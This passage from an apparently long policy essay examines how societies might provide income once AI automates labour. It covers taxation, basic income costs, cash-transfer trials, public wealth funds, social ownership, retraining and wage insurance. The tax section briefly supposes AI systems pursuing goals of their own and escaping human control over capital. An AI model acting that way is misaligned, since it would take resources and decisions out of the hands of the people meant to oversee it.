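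Drago and Laine think demand in an automated economy might come from states, which want territory and military power, and from very rich people, who might want to colonise Mars or excavate the oceans. Companies could also trade with each other. A mining company could sell metal to a robot maker and buy robots from it, and much of the economy might "run in loops that avoid human consumers entirely". This would be bleak, but it would still involve private owners trading in markets.

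The shortage of buyers is therefore most dangerous during the transition. Wages could fall within a few years, before governments pass new taxes or investors find new projects. This danger would exist even if competition did not push firms to automate too much. It is a good argument for replacing lost incomes promptly, but not for the strong version of premise 4.

### Whether automation needs workers' savings

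Workers save part of their wages, and firms invest those savings. If machines replace workers quickly, those savings shrink, which could leave less money for further automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) works out when automation would escape this constraint.

Their model has physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which means AI and robots that do a worker's tasks but that a firm can own and multiply by investing. A fixed share of each kind of income goes into savings. Automation reaches what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway when

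savings from capital and artificial labour ≥ investment needed to maintain the system and automate more tasks

These invented figures show how an economy could get there:

| | Before breakaway | After breakaway |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 95 |
| Income from physical capital | 40 | 38 |
| Income from artificial labour | 10 | 27 |
| Wages | 50 | 30 |
| Owners' savings (40%) | 20 | 26 |
| Workers' savings (10%) | 5 | 3 |
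| Investment needed | 24 | 25 |

At first the owners' savings fall 4 short, and workers' savings cover the difference. Later the owners can pay for everything themselves, even though output has fallen, because income has moved from workers to the owners of machines. In the model, output falls if firms automate tasks that people would have done better. Breakaway can come long before full automation, since people in the example still earn almost a third of all income.

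When firms add more artificial labour, owners' savings always increase, but wages fall only if AI and people are close enough substitutes. Wages fall if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1 divided by physical capital's share of income, and rise if it is below. For example, if that share is 40 per cent, the threshold is 2.5.

In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job still needs a person if it has at least one core task that AI cannot do. If a job has ten core tasks and AI has a 90 per cent chance of being able to do each one, there is a 65 per cent chance that the job still needs someone (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If AI's chance on each task rises to 99 per cent, the chance that the job needs someone falls below 10 per cent. As automation nears completion, the number of jobs and total wages can shrink together, so the few people still employed may be well paid even when society has almost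 no wage income.

Investors might start to rely less on workers' savings even before those savings lost their value. If outside money costs more to raise and it takes time to stop relying on it, they would start early because they would expect wages to shrink.

The model is theoretical and gives no date for breakaway. It assumes how fast automation must advance to count as continuing, and it leaves out foreign savings, which could fund a country's machines before its own owners could. But in the model, investment could continue after workers had nothing to save. This removes one possible reason for the strong version of premise 4, and it also means that owners would no longer need workers even for their savings.

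### Paying for the state without taxing wages

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.) Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), shows why this source would dry up. If *s* is labour's share of output and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their work in response to tax, the most that a tax on wages can raise is

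maximum revenue ÷ output = *s* ÷ (1 + *εs*)

With *ε* at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 29% | 87% | 25% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

American governments together collect about a quarter of GDP in taxes. If the labour share fell below about 29 per cent, taxes on wages could not raise that much, even at a rate of nearly 90 per cent. The revenue need not fall in absolute terms if the economy grows enough, since 1 per cent of an economy a hundred times larger would equal the whole of today's output. The state could then still afford its present services, but it could not use taxes on wages to let everyone share in the growth.

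Korinek and Lockwood expect the tax system to change in two stages. In the first, people do little of the work but still consume most of the output, so governments can tax consumption. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. A 25 per cent rate, for example, has the same effect as taking 20 per cent of both. Unlike a tax on investment returns, a constant consumption tax does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend.

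Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's chatbot subscription, but not a factory's AI or the computers that run it. This conflicts with the case for automation taxes because they consider only how to raise revenue, not whether firms automate too fast. They would also tax rents, meaning returns above what is needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as income from undeveloped land or monopoly profits from AI.

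If nobody earned wages and nobody could evade the tax, an enormous consumption tax would make everyone's consumption almost equal. Owners would still decide how to invest, but everyone would live on equal payments from the government. Korinek and Lockwood call this "effectively collectivizing consumption". It would leave ownership and markets in place, so by the test above even this radical change would count as a reform of the existing system.

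A consumption tax works less well if people consume only a small part of output. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all current US revenue from a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent. In the example where output doubled to 200, consumption was only 74, so the tax would need a rate of about 68 per cent to collect a quarter of output.

In the second stage, AI systems use most of the output to build data centres, power plants and more AI. This could happen because a few owners already have all they want to consume, or because the AI systems pursue goals of their own. Taxes on human spending would then raise too little, so the government would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less for later.

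In the simplest model, the best annual tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 per cent. With more realistic preferences and AI capital that grows by 20 per cent a year, the best tax is about 11 per cent. The higher tax would pay people almost three times as much as the lower one at first, but the capital would grow by about 7 per cent a year instead of 15. After about 14 years, the lower tax would pay more.

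In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a published comment on an earlier version of the paper, Weinzierl (2025) argues that the necessary changes are less radical. Most rich countries already have value added taxes, and Americans can deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income, which makes their income tax resemble a consumption tax. If AI brings abundance, fairly low rates might be enough. Governments also already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, against economists' advice. Weinzierl argues that they do so partly because these taxes make the whole system seem legitimate, and that this reason would be stronger if AI made a few owners immensely rich. The final version of the paper accepts that current tax systems may be fairly well placed to adapt.

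Weinzierl's harder question is who would control taxation in the second stage. People could tax the owners of AI if they still controlled it, but if they did not, it is unclear why the AI systems would pay. An economy in which AI systems owned most capital and decided what to build would count as a new economic system, but no society would have chosen it as a way to share the gains from automation.

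### The intelligence curse

Governments can replace lost spending and tax revenue if they want to, but The Intelligence Curse explains why they might not. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can remove those in power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Technology companies provide free meals and laundry because their staff could otherwise go to a competitor.

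AI that could do all the work would remove the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would gain no revenue by paying them, because the pupils would never earn taxable wages. Workers could not win concessions by striking if machines could replace them immediately. A country that taxed AI companies to support its people might also fear falling behind countries that let those companies reinvest everything. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

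The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need for a productive population. In the 1850s, income from guano, a fertiliser made of bird droppings, let Peru abolish a tax on its people and put off building a modern tax system. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

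Some of the evidence for this parallel is weak. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is poor despite having an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. But untapped minerals provide no income that would let a government ignore its people. *Position*, which uses the same parallel to argue for taxing AI, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman.

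Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were very poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and child deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) argues that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when they fear subversion, as Oman's did in the 1960s and 1970s. Resource income need not leave a population poor, but people may need some way to threaten their rulers in order to share in it.

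AI could weaken that threat as well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that states depend on citizens for security forces and legal systems as well as taxes. A government has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd or that officials will refuse to carry out an order, and it would have less to fear from such refusals if AI did their work. Drago and Laine add that better surveillance could expose revolts before they began. They therefore doubt that autocracies would follow Oman's example.

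None of this would end private ownership or markets. Companies and governments would trade with one another, while most people would have nothing to sell and nobody would have a reason to pay them. The distribution of wealth might also become fixed. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument by Laine that if AI did all work, including founding companies, and gave everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes would grow at the same rate, so a family with a hundred times its neighbour's wealth would stay a hundred times richer. This is the strongest argument for premise 4 if the "present order" includes governments that answer to their people and a chance to rise by working.

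Readers on the forum LessWrong challenged *The Intelligence Curse*. One argued that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to support a general rule about resources. Another thought economic incentives would work too slowly to matter, and that AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying were more likely to take power away from people. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier once the population has no economic role. Their reply is plausible, but it treats the loss of that role as a contributing cause and doesn't settle which danger would come first. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a radically concentrated economy that breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

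Democracies already support many people who produce nothing for sale. Pensioners receive large public payments in most rich countries, and a party that proposed to abolish them would lose the next election. Voting can therefore protect people who have no economic leverage, at least while most other voters work and expect to retire. Nobody knows whether it would still protect them if hardly anyone worked and a few companies supplied most of the state's revenue.

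Norway's history suggests that the order of events matters. The country had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. *Position* concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. If a society automated before changing its institutions, workers could no longer put much pressure on the owners of AI to share their income.

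## Ways to provide income without wages

If most paid work disappeared, people would need some other claim on what the machines produced. The main proposals differ in who would own the machines and in how everyone else would get an income:

| Scheme | Who owns the machines | What people receive |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Private owners, as now | A regular cash payment from the government |
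| Universal basic capital | Everyone, through personal accounts | Returns on their own assets |
| Public wealth fund | Private owners and a state fund | Dividends, or public services that the fund pays for |
| Social ownership | The public, through the state or cooperatives | A share of output that voters, members or planners decide on |

### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has more than 260 million adults, so a UBI of $1,000 a month for each would cost at least $3.1 trillion a year. That is about 9 per cent of the country's GDP of roughly $34 trillion, and more than a third of what American governments collect in taxes.

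The net cost to taxpayers is smaller, because most people would both pay and receive. Suppose a flat tax of 9.2 per cent on all income funded the scheme. Someone on $50,000 a year would pay $4,600 and receive $12,000, while someone on $300,000 would pay $27,600 and end up $15,600 worse off. People on about $130,000 would break even. The real rate would have to be higher, because no government taxes every dollar of GDP.

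But $12,000 a year does not replace wages. If workers receive 60 per cent of national income, their pay and benefits come to about $20 trillion, or $78,000 per adult, employed or not.

The public could also own assets and live on the returns. If the assets returned 4 per cent a year after inflation, paying each adult $12,000 a year would require $300,000 of assets per adult, or $78 trillion in total. Norway's oil fund holds about $300,000 per resident, but Norway has fewer than six million people and built the fund by selling oil and gas to other countries.

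If AI doubled output and prices stayed the same, all of this would become much easier to afford:

| | Output of $34 trillion | Output of $68 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 9.2% of GDP | 4.6% of GDP |
| Fund that could pay it at 4% | 2.3 years of GDP | 1.1 years of GDP |
| Monthly payment that takes 9.2% of GDP | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Replacing today's labour income in full | 60% of GDP | 30% of GDP |

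In the last row, every adult would get about $6,500 a month. If public services still cost what they do now, total taxes would be about 43 per cent of the doubled output, roughly the share France collects today. The government would have to tax consumption and capital to raise this, since there would be no wages to tax. If AI's gains are as small as the low estimates, a country could not afford payments close to this size, but most people would still have jobs.

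A universal basic income leaves the same people owning the same companies and lets markets direct production, so even a very large one would be a reform of the present system.

### Universal high income

Elon Musk's "universal high income" is a UBI large enough to live on comfortably. He gave no amount in his April 2026 post. A payment of $5,000 a month would cost $15.6 trillion a year, or 46 per cent of present GDP and 23 per cent if GDP doubled.

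The Washington Times reports that Musk also argued the payments would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". His reasoning is valid if output grows enough. If people spend $100 on 100 goods, the government could hand out another $50 of new money without raising prices, as long as output grew to 150 goods. Widerquist accepts in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that this could happen, but calls the prediction "wishful thinking".

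The payments might arrive before the extra goods do, which could raise prices. Robots also cannot make more of everything people want. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* joked that everyone would get to live in a penthouse, but a building has only one top floor, and people with larger incomes would bid up its rent. Funding the payments with taxes instead of new money would reduce the risk of general inflation, because owners would have less to spend when everyone else had more.

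### The German debate

German politicians began to discuss basic income as an answer to AI in autumn 2026. On 13 October, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, left open the option of using it to respond to upheaval in the labour market, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026).

Three weeks later, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI destroyed jobs. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had always been rather reserved on the subject and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that the country would have to think about many such questions in the coming years. He did not endorse a basic income, and his answer was less favourable than some campaigners' accounts of it. It was still newsworthy because his party, the Christian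 Democrats, has always opposed the idea.

The official German forecast gives little reason for such a large change. Mureithi reports that Andrea Nahles, head of the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and perhaps create as many. About 46 million people work in Germany, so even if AI created no new jobs, the loss would be under 2 per cent.

### What happened when people received cash

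The largest American trial of a guaranteed income gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. OpenAI, through the non-profit laboratory OpenResearch, supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) examines how the payments affected work. The participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by 40 per cent. The organisers randomly assigned participants to the two groups, and 96 per cent of participants answered the final survey.

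According to figures revised in January 2026, people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, leaving a net gain of about 72 cents. The effects grew over the three years.

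People spent most of the freed time on leisure. Supporters of basic income, such as Scott Santens, expect a secure income to help people hold out for better jobs, but the trial found no improvement in job quality. Its estimates rule out an hourly wage gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients who were out of work stayed out for 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8. They showed more interest in starting businesses but did not start more.

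Recipients also reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. In later results from the same trial, OpenResearch found that parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely.

Vivalt and colleagues compare their trial with several smaller ones:

| Programme | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month for 3 years | Moderate fall |
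| Compton Pledge | About $450 a month for 2 years | Moderate fall in income other than the payments |
| Baby's First Years | $333 a month for 6 years | None found among mothers |
| Chelsea Eats | $400 a month, November 2020 to August 2021 | None found |

The size and length of the payments probably explain some of the difference, although the trials also covered different people at different times. Chelsea's trial took place during the pandemic, when many people could not have found more work even if they had wanted it.

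### Alaska's dividend

A trial gives money to a few people, so it cannot show what happens when everyone in an economy receives it. Alaska's dividend comes closer to showing this. Since 1982, the state has made a yearly payment to almost every resident, including children, from a fund that invests part of its oil royalties. Through 2019, the payment ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) estimates how many Alaskans would have worked without the state's cash dividend. It compares Alaska after the payments began with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states that had resembled it beforehand. The study found no effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent. Some of these people may have cut their hours, while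 others may have taken a part-time job instead of not working.

Evidence from lottery winners suggests that the dividend alone should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think this loss didn't appear because Alaskans spend the money locally and local businesses hire people to serve them. Consistent with this, the effect on employment was close to zero in industries that sell locally, while industries that compete with the rest of the world showed signs of a reduced supply of workers. The dividend may also be too small to make many people leave their jobs. Even the $2,072 paid in 2015 was only about a sixth of $12,000.

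### Why trials say little about an economy without jobs

Most of this research is about whether people work less when they receive money, which matters a great deal today. If every American adult received $1,000 a month and reacted as the households in the OpenResearch trial did, earnings would fall by almost $900 billion a year, or 2.6 per cent of GDP, though this is a crude extrapolation from young people on low incomes. But if machines did the work, people could stop working without reducing output.

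Unlike people with no prospect of a wage, people in the trials could also earn more if the payments fell short, and they knew they would need a job again when the three years were over. A payment that comfortably supplements a salary of $30,000 might leave someone poor if it were their only income.

Alaska's payments seem to have protected jobs because recipients spent more and businesses needed people to do the extra work. If a restaurant has robot cooks, extra spending by customers gives the owner a reason to buy more robots instead. Donors funded the OpenResearch payments and oil funds Alaska's, so neither case shows how owners would respond to heavy taxes or whether voters would keep supporting the payments.

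The trials show that people on low incomes can manage unconditional cash sensibly. They spend it mostly on ordinary consumption, and few stop working. These findings are useful for designing help during a transition, when many people will still have jobs. They are much weaker evidence about a society where nobody has a job, including how people would feel without work.

### Giving everyone capital

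A UBI depends on the government continuing to pay it. Universal basic capital would instead make every person an owner of productive assets, with the legal rights of any other shareholder. This would keep private ownership but extend it to far more people. The richest 10 per cent of Americans own 93 per cent of shares, according to Gardels, who argues for universal investment accounts in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

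Sam Altman, once the best-known supporter of universal basic income (UBI) in the AI industry, said in an interview on 30 April 2026 (date from The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*) that he believed in UBI less than he used to. He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", according to Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

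A share in compute would give each person a right to some computing power, which they could use or sell. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to owners of compute, so a fair share of compute would provide a fair share of nearly all income. Until then, it would be risky to live on, because the price of computing power has been falling fast. Weeks objects that credits from private companies would make people depend on those companies, and wants legislation and progressive taxes instead.

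Capital accounts are cheap if a country starts early. At 4 per cent a year, $92,500 invested at birth grows to $300,000 by age 30, enough to pay $1,000 a month from then on. About 3.6 million Americans are born each year, so a deposit for each would cost $333 billion a year, or 1 per cent of GDP. If the accounts went back to the government when their owners died, the scheme could eventually pay for itself.

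However, nobody would receive anything for 30 years, and people already alive would get no account. If AI removed most jobs by 2040, the payments would start too late. Existing programs are also much smaller. A 2025 US law provides $1,000 accounts for children born from 2025 to 2028. At the same rate of return, each account would pay about $130 a year from age 30.

A government would also have to decide whether people may sell their assets. If it allows sales, some people will spend or lose the money, and ownership will gradually concentrate again. An asset that people can't sell is more like a pension. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer proposed a compromise in which every adult would receive coupons to exchange for company shares. They could swap these shares for others but not for cash, and the shares would return to the state when the owner died.

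### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund holds assets collectively. OpenAI proposed one for the United States in April 2026. Under the plan, which Gardels quotes, the fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The plan leaves open where the money would come from, and OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

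Altman has been more specific elsewhere. According to Gardels, he has suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all of them, its stake in each company after *n* years would be

1 − 0.975^*n*

That is 22 per cent after ten years and 50 per cent after about 27. In July 2026, Altman was reportedly floating a much smaller, one-off version in which leading AI companies would each give 5 per cent of their equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

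A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would create a sovereign wealth fund through a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the largest American AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill covers companies with annual AI sales above $200 million. Sanders' office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and says that a 5 per cent dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

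The $1,000 payment would be annual. If $7 trillion is half the value of these companies, they are worth $14 trillion in total, less than a fifth of the $78 trillion needed to pay $1,000 a month. Altman's 5 per cent would pay about $100 per person a year. For the public to live on income from the fund, AI companies would have to grow enormously, or the fund would have to own much of the rest of the economy too.

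Even the first $1,000 is uncertain. Most of these companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares or make the companies pay out more. A fall in share prices would also put people's dividends at risk because the fund would own half the shares, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not.

The fund would give the government power over companies as well as income. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use its votes to block corporate decisions that harm the public, and Sanders says that Americans must be able to slow AI down. A government that owned half of each company could therefore both restrain automation and share its proceeds, which the dilemma presents as alternatives. However, slowing AI's growth would usually reduce the dividends.

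The idea of a public stake has support beyond the left. In June, Donald Trump planned to meet AI companies to discuss giving Americans equity in them, though no legal mechanism for this existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance said Trump favoured a public stake and preferred "pre-distribution" to cash payments. Pre-distribution means giving people assets or opportunities in advance, so that the government needs to redistribute less income later. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) also finds support in both parties for turning more wage earners into owners.

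A fund would need less money if it bought its shares before AI raised profits. Suppose AI doubles output and labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Income from capital then rises 4.5 times, from $13.6 trillion to $61.2 trillion. If share prices rose in proportion, a fund that had bought $17 trillion of shares beforehand would end up with the $78 trillion it needed. This estimate is optimistic, because part of the extra profit would go to people who paid for new machines, and investors who expect a boom have already bid up the price of AI companies. Still, a government that waited until wages had collapsed would have to pay far more for the same shares or take them from owners with much more to lose.

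A fund the size of Sanders's would reform the present economic system rather than replace it. A fund of $78 trillion would be a borderline case, because it would equal more than two fifths of American households' total wealth, which was roughly $180 trillion in late 2025, including homes. Even as written, Sanders's bill could lead to a new system if AI companies came to produce most of the country's output, because the public would then own about half of the economy.

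### The case for social ownership

Socialists argue that sharing income is not enough, because whoever owns the machines decides what they make and where to invest. Owners could threaten to move abroad whenever a government tried to raise the payments, and people without jobs could not go on strike. On this view, a UBI would leave most of the population living on an allowance, and only owning the machines would give them control. Mureithi supports basic income but shares part of this worry, and warns that companies could use the policy to win acceptance of automation while keeping the gains.

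A second argument is about who deserves the profits. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, says that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so its wealth should benefit everyone. Automation also weakens a traditional defence of profit as a reward for founding and running firms. If AI founded and ran firms, shareholders would contribute only their permission to use what they own.

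The best-known reply concerns information. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state which owned all the factories could not work out how to use them. Nobody would buy or sell machines and materials, so they would have no meaningful prices, and a planner could not tell whether it was better to build a bridge from steel or concrete. Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that the necessary knowledge, such as a shopkeeper's knowledge of which customers will accept a different brand, is scattered among millions of people, who often use it without being able to write it down.

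Lange returned to the question in an essay published in 1967, after his death, calling the market a "computing device of the pre-electronic age". AI makes it more plausible than it was then that computers could do the market's job. It can handle far more data than any planning ministry and could ask people what they want. But what people say they want often differs from what they choose when they have to give up something else for it. An economy run by AI might also be much more complicated than the one Lange had in mind.

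Market socialists can avoid most of the objection about information, because their publicly owned firms would still compete for customers and use prices.

The reply about incentives is harder to dismiss. Managers of state firms have often wasted money because they expected the government to rescue them, and rewarding a factory by the weight of the nails it produces encourages it to make heavy ones. AI managers would not get lazy, but they would pursue whatever target people set, even a bad one. Politicians would also have their own reasons for choosing targets, such as winning the next election.

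Public ownership does not guarantee that the public benefits, as Equatorial Guinea's experience with oil shows. A government that owned all the AI would control the country's income, and probably its police and army too. People would need strong democratic institutions to benefit from public ownership, just as they would to keep receiving a UBI.

Social ownership of most productive assets is one way to provide income after wages disappear. It would be a new economic system, with or without central planning. A tax on private owners could fund the same payments, so the case for preferring social ownership to the other options depends on who should hold power.

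### Countries that own little AI

Each of these schemes requires a government that can tax or own the companies making the profits, and many governments could do neither. The outsourcing industry in the Philippines, which includes its call centres, employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned around $38 billion, or 8 per cent of GDP. If an American bank replaced its Filipino call centre with AI, it would pay an American AI company instead. The sale would be made and the profit earned outside the Philippines, so the Philippine government could not tax either.

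A UBI would also be much harder to afford there. The country has roughly 75 million adults and had a GDP of about $460 billion in 2024. Paying each adult $100 a month, a tenth of the American amount, would cost $90 billion a year, or a fifth of GDP. A fund earning 4 per cent a year would need $2.25 trillion to cover that, almost five times GDP.

Germany is in a better position because its firms and consumers buy a great deal of AI, even though much of it comes from American companies. In the interview that started the October debate, Wildberger said the country had to tax the "extremely high" revenue from AI, and that companies should pay tax where growth takes place. The money would help people retrain for work such as care or skilled trades. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* that by the end of the day he said he wanted growth and was not talking about new taxes.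 A tax on sales would apply to foreign companies whose profits Germany cannot tax, though they might pass it on to German customers. The United States has also threatened tariffs on countries with similar taxes on digital services.

Poorer countries would still gain something from cheap AI, such as better medical advice and teaching, especially if they could run open models on their own computers. People there could also keep producing food and services for one another. But a country that loses its exports cannot pay for imported fuel and medicine. Countries with minerals or energy that data centres need could sell them. Others could buy shares in foreign companies, as Norway does, if they had the money.

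The remaining option is for countries that own AI to share the income with people abroad. Sanders's argument supports this, since the collective knowledge of humanity includes what Filipinos and Nigerians have written, but his bill would pay only Americans. If its dividend were split among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. If AI doubled American output, 1 per cent of the new total would pay $100 a month to about 570 million people abroad. Rich countries give about 0.3 per cent of their income in aid.

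## Policies that combine automation with continued employment

Premise 5 is that a society has no option besides strict regulation and a new economic system. A policy that let firms automate while most people kept paid work would refute it, at least for as long as the policy worked. The main candidates are steering AI towards tools that make workers more valuable, retraining, insurance against lost wages, shorter working weeks and public jobs. All of them require that there still be work that employers or taxpayers will pay people to do.

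### Steering AI towards new tasks

A skill earns good pay when a valuable activity requires it and few people have it. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep traffic apart, but crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within three days. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) uses this comparison to explain how AI can raise or lower the value of workers' knowledge.

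Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They think only technologies that create new tasks clearly meet this definition. They imagine several AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives instructions simple enough for an untrained person to maintain a plane, so airlines no longer need to pay for training and experience, even if a person still does the work. Another teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which few people can do.

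New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past, and more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. The evidence about AI tools is more limited. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers suggests repairs and has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but Acemoglu and colleagues say they have no data on its effect on wages. On a Chinese delivery platform, a chatbot that converts between speech and text helped workers with hearing impairments get customer reviews as good as other workers'.

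Companies may neglect such tools even when they would be productive. Suppose a firm's specialists produce $10 million of output and earn $6 million, well above what they could earn elsewhere. If a machine and cheaper staff could produce $9 million of output at a cost of $4 million, replacing the specialists would raise the owners' profit from $4 million to $5 million, even though output would fall. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame this neglect on the AI industry's fixation on AGI.

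They think governments have the most influence in health care and education, which make up about 24 per cent of US GDP and depend heavily on public money. As a precedent, the share of hospitals using electronic health records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in under a decade after a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to promote them. But those hospitals were adopting a known technology, and it is harder to work out which technology will raise demand for nurses.

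Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, objects that the definition contains conflicting goals, because expanding what workers can do usually makes their skills less scarce. A tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work helps nurses but exposes doctors to competition. Universal schooling likewise made the skills of the few people who could already read less scarce, yet it is not generally considered anti-worker. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict a tool's effects. Acemoglu and colleagues support this doubt when they guess that an assistant that helps cleaners work independently and an Amazon app that monitors drivers use much the same technology. Furman (2024), in *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past*, would change economic policy instead of algorithms.

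These objections weigh heavily against a general subsidy for "pro-worker" AI, but less against a public hospital that tries out a tool and checks what happens to its staff and patients before deciding whether to buy more.

Steering stops working when AI learns new tasks as quickly as people do. If AI takes over ten tasks in a decade and ten new ones appear, but AI can do eight of the new ones, people end up with eight fewer tasks than before. Acemoglu and colleagues think that AGI is distant and that AI is more useful as a collaborator because it is too unreliable to work alone. The second argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

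### Retraining

Retraining moves people from work that machines can do to work that still needs a person. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) followed some American workers for ten years after they were laid off. Those who enrolled in further education were 5 percentage points more likely to have a job at the end than similar workers who did not, and those with jobs earned 6 per cent more. Together, these effects imply that average earnings were roughly 14 per cent higher, counting people without work as earning nothing. People who choose to study may be more determined, which could account for some of the difference.

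Job-search help is cheaper, and the evidence for it can be stronger. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) describes a programme that selected unemployment claimants at random for this help. Those selected returned to work sooner and earned more, and the state saved more in benefits than it spent. Most of the effect appeared within six months.

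Both results come from labour markets with plenty of jobs to move into. If vacancies are scarce, a retrained worker may get a job that another applicant would have got. Retraining also has to lead to an occupation that lasts long enough to recover the cost. A one-year course that costs $40,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises earnings by $5,000 a year, takes eight years to pay for itself. If AI takes over the new occupation after four years, the worker has lost $20,000. Long courses therefore become too risky well before AI can do everything, while short ones linked to a particular employer remain worthwhile for longer.

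### Insurance against lower wages

Wage insurance, unlike unemployment insurance, pays people after they take a new job that pays less than their old one. The United States has offered it to some workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. If their new job paid less than $50,000 a year, the government made up half the difference between their old and new wages, up to about $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

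*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman and colleagues, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Eligible workers returned to work faster, and their employment rate was about 10 percentage points higher in the first two years. A review of this research in Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) notes that the programme paid for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. The review describes the results from Canada and Germany as less encouraging. The Canadian scheme was more generous, replacing three quarters of lost earnings, but raised full-time employment by only about 4 percentage points.

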